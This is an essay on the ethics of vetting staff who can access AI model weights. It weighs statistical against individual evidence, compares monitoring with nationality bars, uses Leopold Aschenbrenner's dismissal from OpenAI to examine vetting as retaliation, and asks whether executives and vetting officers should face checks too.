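Thomson suspects that people find the evidence lacking in these cases because it has no causal connection to the act. A witness who says the cab looked red would supply that connection, because if the cab was red, that would explain what he saw. So would news that Red Cab's drivers had been at a drunken company party that evening. The share of red cabs in town explains nothing about this accident. Thomson thinks a jury that relies on the odds alone can be right only by luck, and she sympathises with people who call that unjust. She doesn't claim that witnesses are more reliable than statistics.

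The legal scholar Frederick Schauer is much more comfortable with generalisations. According to the Harvard Gazette (2003), he defends laws that single out pit bulls because the breed is more likely to attack people, though he accepts that many of the dogs, probably most, are harmless. *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001), a draft chapter of his book, describes a witness who lost her glasses in a crash and thinks she read a company's name on a bus 300 feet away in fog. A court would probably let a jury hear her but would reject proof that the company runs 80% of the town's buses, although the statistic may well be better evidence.

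Schauer also argues that using individual evidence, like judging by role, depends on generalising. A blind passenger who recognises a bus by its sound relies on other buses he has heard. Similarly, an investigator who worries about an engineer's hidden payment relies on what she knows about other people who hid payments.

Thomson can accept this, since she grants that our confidence in a causal explanation may ultimately rest on statistics. She still wants some assurance that the evidence is connected to what this person did. But Schauer shows that a company can't defend individual vetting just by calling it more accurate. He also allows, in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), that even sound generalisations may sometimes have to give way to justice.

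Both were writing mainly about courts, which decide what has already happened. A company deciding on access is worried about something that may never happen, and it can sometimes act without making a claim about anybody. If it adopts a two-person rule, it isn't judging whether a particular engineer is honest, so it can't be right about him merely by luck. Telling him he is too dangerous to employ is much closer to a verdict.

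A company also has options that a court lacks. Schauer discusses a puzzle by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, in which 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 bought tickets. Any given spectator is slightly more likely than not to have sneaked in, yet it would be outrageous to pick one and make him pay. A statistician might charge each spectator about half the price of a ticket. Courts don't do that, but a company can do something similar with a two-person rule, which puts a small burden on everyone in the role and ends nobody's career. Barring Mei's whole group is more like charging some spectators the full price and letting the rest go.

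### What respect might require

In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), the legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson argues that people are individuals in the morally important sense because they make their own choices and partly shape their own characters. Anyone judging a person should therefore "take account of and give reasonable weight to" evidence of those choices, where it is relevant and reasonably available, and should leave room for her to choose when predicting what she will do. Eidelson is writing about race in American constitutional law, but his account applies more broadly. It gives grounds for objecting to some generalisations about people, but not all, and it allows the use of statistics, as he had already argued in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013).

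By this standard, a company that has worked with Mei for five years treats her disrespectfully if it bars her without looking at her record. Her file might already show a relevant choice she made, such as reporting a stranger who asked about her work.

A defender of the bar could reply that good character offers little protection if a government threatens Mei's parents. Evidence of her character would then be less relevant, and ignoring it less insulting. But Mei could still report a threat, and a company that assumes she would give in gives her no chance to do so. The company might do better to give all its staff a safe way to report pressure on their families.

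Eidelson distinguishes this from disrespect that depends on social convention. Spitting in someone's direction is insulting largely because people understand it as an insult, and a person who knows this and does it anyway shows too little concern for the harm. If a useful practice has only this fault, he thinks it may be better to change what people take it to mean than to give it up. For example, a two-person rule that applied only to junior immigrants could look like an accusation, but it would look routine if the chief scientist also needed a second person's approval.

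### Three rules at one company

Suppose an AI company has three rules. It logs and reviews what everyone with access to the weights does with them. It bars citizens of one named country from the weights. It also refuses access to anyone who hides a foreign payment. So far, the third rule has affected only Owen, the applicant for the inference job, who left $40,000 from a foreign firm off his disclosure form.

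| | Monitoring everyone with weight access | Barring citizens of a named country | Refusing Owen over the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Staff can take a different post | Nobody chooses where they are born | He chose what to put on the form |
| Equality of burden | The same for everyone in the role | Heavy for one group, nothing for the rest | Falls on him alone |
| Stigma | Little, if senior staff are included | Severe, and it may spread to others with similar names | Severe if the reason gets out |
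| Chance to rebut | He can explain anything odd in the logs | None, unless the company allows exceptions | Good, if he sees the evidence |
| Compensation | Part of the salary | An equally good job, if there is one | None if he lied, but something if the company was wrong |

Monitoring does best in this comparison, mainly because it places little burden on each person and does not involve accusing anyone. It would do much worse if the company also read private messages or tracked people at home.

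Owen bears a heavy burden that his colleagues don't, but this isn't necessarily unfair, because it results from something he did. The evidence also comes closer to what Thomson wanted. A plan to sell the weights would explain why he hid the payment, but so would embarrassment or a badly worded question. The chance to rebut is therefore more important for him than for someone the company merely monitors. He might produce a contract showing that he translated a manual for the firm, or show that the form asked only about employers.

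Barring one nationality does worst on nearly every row. It could still prevent some thefts, and under the decision rule it can be a better choice than trusting everyone when the possible loss is large enough. Someone who believes that a stolen model could kill thousands of people may reasonably think this justifies being unfair to a few hundred engineers. But that argument works only if the company has no fairer measure that would protect the weights about as well. Even then, the engineers would be bearing a burden for everyone else's safety, and the company would owe them compensation, such as equally paid work with similar prospects.

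### Do people choose their roles?

One argument that role-based rules are fair is that nobody has to take a job guarding model weights. This is fairly convincing in Owen's case, because he can read about the monitoring before he applies, and if he dislikes it, he can look for a different job or ask for more money. His consent makes a reasonable condition easier to defend, but it wouldn't justify every condition. For example, an employer can't justify reading an engineer's medical records by pointing out that he applied for the job.

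The argument is weaker when the condition is added after an employee has started work. The NASA contractors who challenged their background checks had worked at the laboratory for years before the government introduced the checks. An engineer who joined an AI company in 2023 may have a mortgage to pay and shares she would lose by leaving, and Mei's right to stay in the country may depend on her job. A company that tightens its rules can give existing staff plenty of notice and let those who object move to a comparable post without losing pay.

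Choice also means less when a career depends on access. Only a few companies build frontier models. If one of them asks intrusive questions, Owen can go to another, but if they all adopt the same standard, his only alternative is to leave the field. A common standard would make vetting more consistent, which benefits applicants, but it would also remove much of the choice that was supposed to make vetting fair. The companies would then need to justify each question by the danger the job poses.

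Judging people by role can also be a way of judging them by group, such as nationality. In the earlier example, 600 of the company's 3,000 staff are foreign. If 50 of the 100 people who can read the weights are foreign, about 8% of the foreign staff face extra monitoring, compared with 2% of the Americans. This isn't unfair if the company has graded the posts honestly, since the weights are equally dangerous in anyone's hands. It would be unfair if managers had graded the inference team strictly because many of its members were foreign, and graded a mostly American team with the same permissions more leniently. One test is whether the managers would keep the grades if the two teams swapped staff. Grading permissions instead of job titles would make such favouritism easier to spot.

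### Is individual evidence fairer?

Judging people one at a time requires knowing a lot about them. An adjudicator could excuse the debt of Nadia, the researcher with the brother abroad, only after learning about her husband's unemployment and her son's operation, though neither of them had applied for anything. Questions about health and politics are more intrusive still, and may discourage people from seeing a doctor or joining a campaign. A two-person rule requires none of this information, so the less individual approach can intrude less on privacy.

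Eidelson's account doesn't require a company to pry into people's private lives. It covers evidence that is relevant and reasonably available, and a stranger's medical history is often neither. A company could also let Nadia decide. She could explain the debt and work under the normal rules, or keep her family's affairs private and accept that a colleague must approve more of her actions. She has a real choice only if the second option is tolerable.

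Individual judgement also depends on who is judging. An adjudicator may treat Nadia's brother at a state telecoms firm as a threat but an Englishman's business partner at the same firm as harmless. Schauer argues that a town that bans all vehicles from a park to keep it quiet will exclude some silent bicycles, but may still make fewer mistakes than wardens who judge the noise of each vehicle. A fixed rule, such as refusing anyone convicted of stealing an employer's data in the past five years, leaves an adjudicator less room for prejudice. But the people who write the rules may be prejudiced too, including whoever drew up the list of barred countries.

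Secret evidence removes much of the appeal of judging people individually. If the government advises against Nadia without explanation, her company can't tell whether the recommendation is based on anything she did. It might rest on a recorded meeting with an intelligence officer, or on a computer program that gives high risk scores to people with relatives in certain cities.

Thomson imagines that Alfred claims to "know" Bert's lottery tickets will lose and tells him to throw them away. If Bert later learns that Alfred was only going by the odds, he has a right to complain even if the tickets lost, because Alfred had implied that he had inside information. Thomson adds that the more the listener could lose, the surer the speaker must be. An agency that tells a company "do not grant access" likewise invites the company to rely on its word, with Nadia's career at stake. If the agency can't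 reveal its evidence, it should at least say whether it has a fact about her own conduct or only a statistical match.

### Vetting as a way to punish critics

Vetting gives managers a respectable reason to examine an employee they dislike. They can suspend her access without formally disciplining her, then refuse to discuss the reason because it is confidential. They can also search her files until they find something. Suppose an employee has shared 200 documents, and each has a 1% chance of breaking some confidentiality rule. If those chances are independent, there is about an 87% chance that at least one document breaks a rule. A company that searches only its critics will therefore probably find violations, even if its other employees break the rules just as often.

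Some of this can happen without malice. Many loyal safety researchers believe that AI should slow down or that its benefits should be shared. Recruiters look for people with these views, so a security officer may sincerely regard an employee who holds them as a risk.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI shows how hard these cases are to judge from outside. He worked on the company's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* (April 2024) cited one unnamed person who said OpenAI had dismissed him and another researcher.

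Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that June that he had written a memo calling OpenAI's protection against theft by foreign actors "egregiously insufficient", and had sent it to some board members after a serious security incident. Human resources then gave him an official warning for going to the board. Months later, he said, a company lawyer questioned him about his views on AI, about whether the government should be involved, and about whether he and his team were loyal. OpenAI searched his digital records and found that he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers. He said that such sharing was normal at the time and that he had checked the document for sensitive material. He also said OpenAI told him it would have given him only a warning for the leak if he had not already received one over the memo.

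OpenAI's official reason for firing him was that he had leaked internal information, according to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025). A spokesperson said that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that raising them "did not lead to his separation" (*A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, 2024, a New York Times report reprinted in The Star). She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

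Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that he raised security concerns and that the company's stated reason for firing him was a leak. They disagree about whether his concerns contributed to the dismissal. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI had promoted him a few months earlier, which suggests that his work was good but also that the company wasn't set on punishing him for the memo. He said OpenAI also accused him of being unforthcoming because he couldn't at first remember who had received the document. He may have been hiding something, or he may have forgotten details about a file more than six months old. He turned down equity worth nearly $1 million because accepting it would have required signing a non-disclosure agreement, which left him free to speak but doesn't prove that he was right.

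Goldman also reports that two people claimed to have heard him reveal at a party how many specialised chips OpenAI had. He and the man he was supposedly talking to both deny it. Even if it happened, it wouldn't show whether the dismissal was fair, because OpenAI dismissed him for a different leak.

### Taking the decision away from the manager

An independent reviewer could have checked several of these claims. She could have read the document, found out whether colleagues had shared similar ones, and compared what happened to them. OpenAI's explanation would look much stronger if it had dismissed others for the same thing, while the explanation given by the memo's author would look much stronger if dozens of people had done it and only he lost his job. The reviewer could also have checked when the search of his files began and who asked for it.

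A reviewer needs access to the whole file and the power to restore an employee's access, or her opinion may change nothing. The company can still suspend access at once if it fears a theft, provided it keeps paying the employee and sets a deadline for the review. Finding a suitable reviewer is harder. One whom management chooses and pays may want to be hired again, and one from outside would have to see some of the company's secrets. The board is an alternative, but staff will use it only if they can do so safely, and Aschenbrenner says he received a warning for writing to his company's board.

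Separating security decisions from management would help earlier in the process. A manager could report a concern but not open an investigation or decide its result, and the security team would work from written criteria about conduct. The team could ask an employee where he sent a document but not what he thinks about government control of AI. But managers often know their staff best, and a security officer who has never met an engineer may mistake an unusual working pattern for a threat when the engineer's manager could have explained it. Managers should therefore be able to give evidence, and the employee should be able to answer it.

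Separation is also limited at the top, because the head of security usually reports to the chief executive. If an employee has accused the chief executive of neglecting security, somebody else has to make the final decision about that employee.

### Should executives face the same checks?

The simplest argument for checking executives is that they can do at least as much harm as engineers. A company that expects a junior salesperson to report a relationship with someone at a major customer has even more reason to expect it of a chief executive, who can change the terms of the sale. Executives who have to answer the vetting questions themselves may also remove some of the pointless ones. Sharing the burden reduces stigma too, because it is hard to treat monitoring as a sign of distrust when it applies to the person who ordered it.

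People can also be less willing to question someone who is successful. Before OpenAI, Aschenbrenner worked at a charity founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in a huge fraud. He told Patel that he hadn't known about the fraud but had known that Bankman-Fried was narcissistic and took extreme risks. He said people tend to give successful chief executives "a pass on their behavior". A compulsory check makes it a little harder to overlook such behavior.

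There are good arguments against identical checks, though. A file on a chief executive's debts and affairs would be useful to a rival, a foreign intelligence service or a director who wanted to replace him. If a government agency compiled it, officials would gain some power over a private company that might need to oppose them. If company staff did the check, it might be a formality, because they would know he could dismiss them. And logging which files he opens would miss most of the harm he could do, which comes from giving orders.

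These objections are mostly about who does the checking and what they look for, so they don't justify an exemption. An outside firm could examine the chief executive's finances and conflicts of interest by the same standard as everyone else's and report only to independent directors. If he has a conflict, the firm could tell them so and say what they should do about it, but keep the private details to itself unless he disputes the finding.

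Vetting officers need checks for a different reason. They know which employees are in debt and which have relatives a foreign government could threaten, so they have something close to a list of people worth recruiting. They could also clear a friend or invent a concern about an enemy. A company can have two officers decide each case, log every file they open, and bring in outsiders to vet the officers. This meets the objection that whoever vets the officers would need vetting too, and so on without end.
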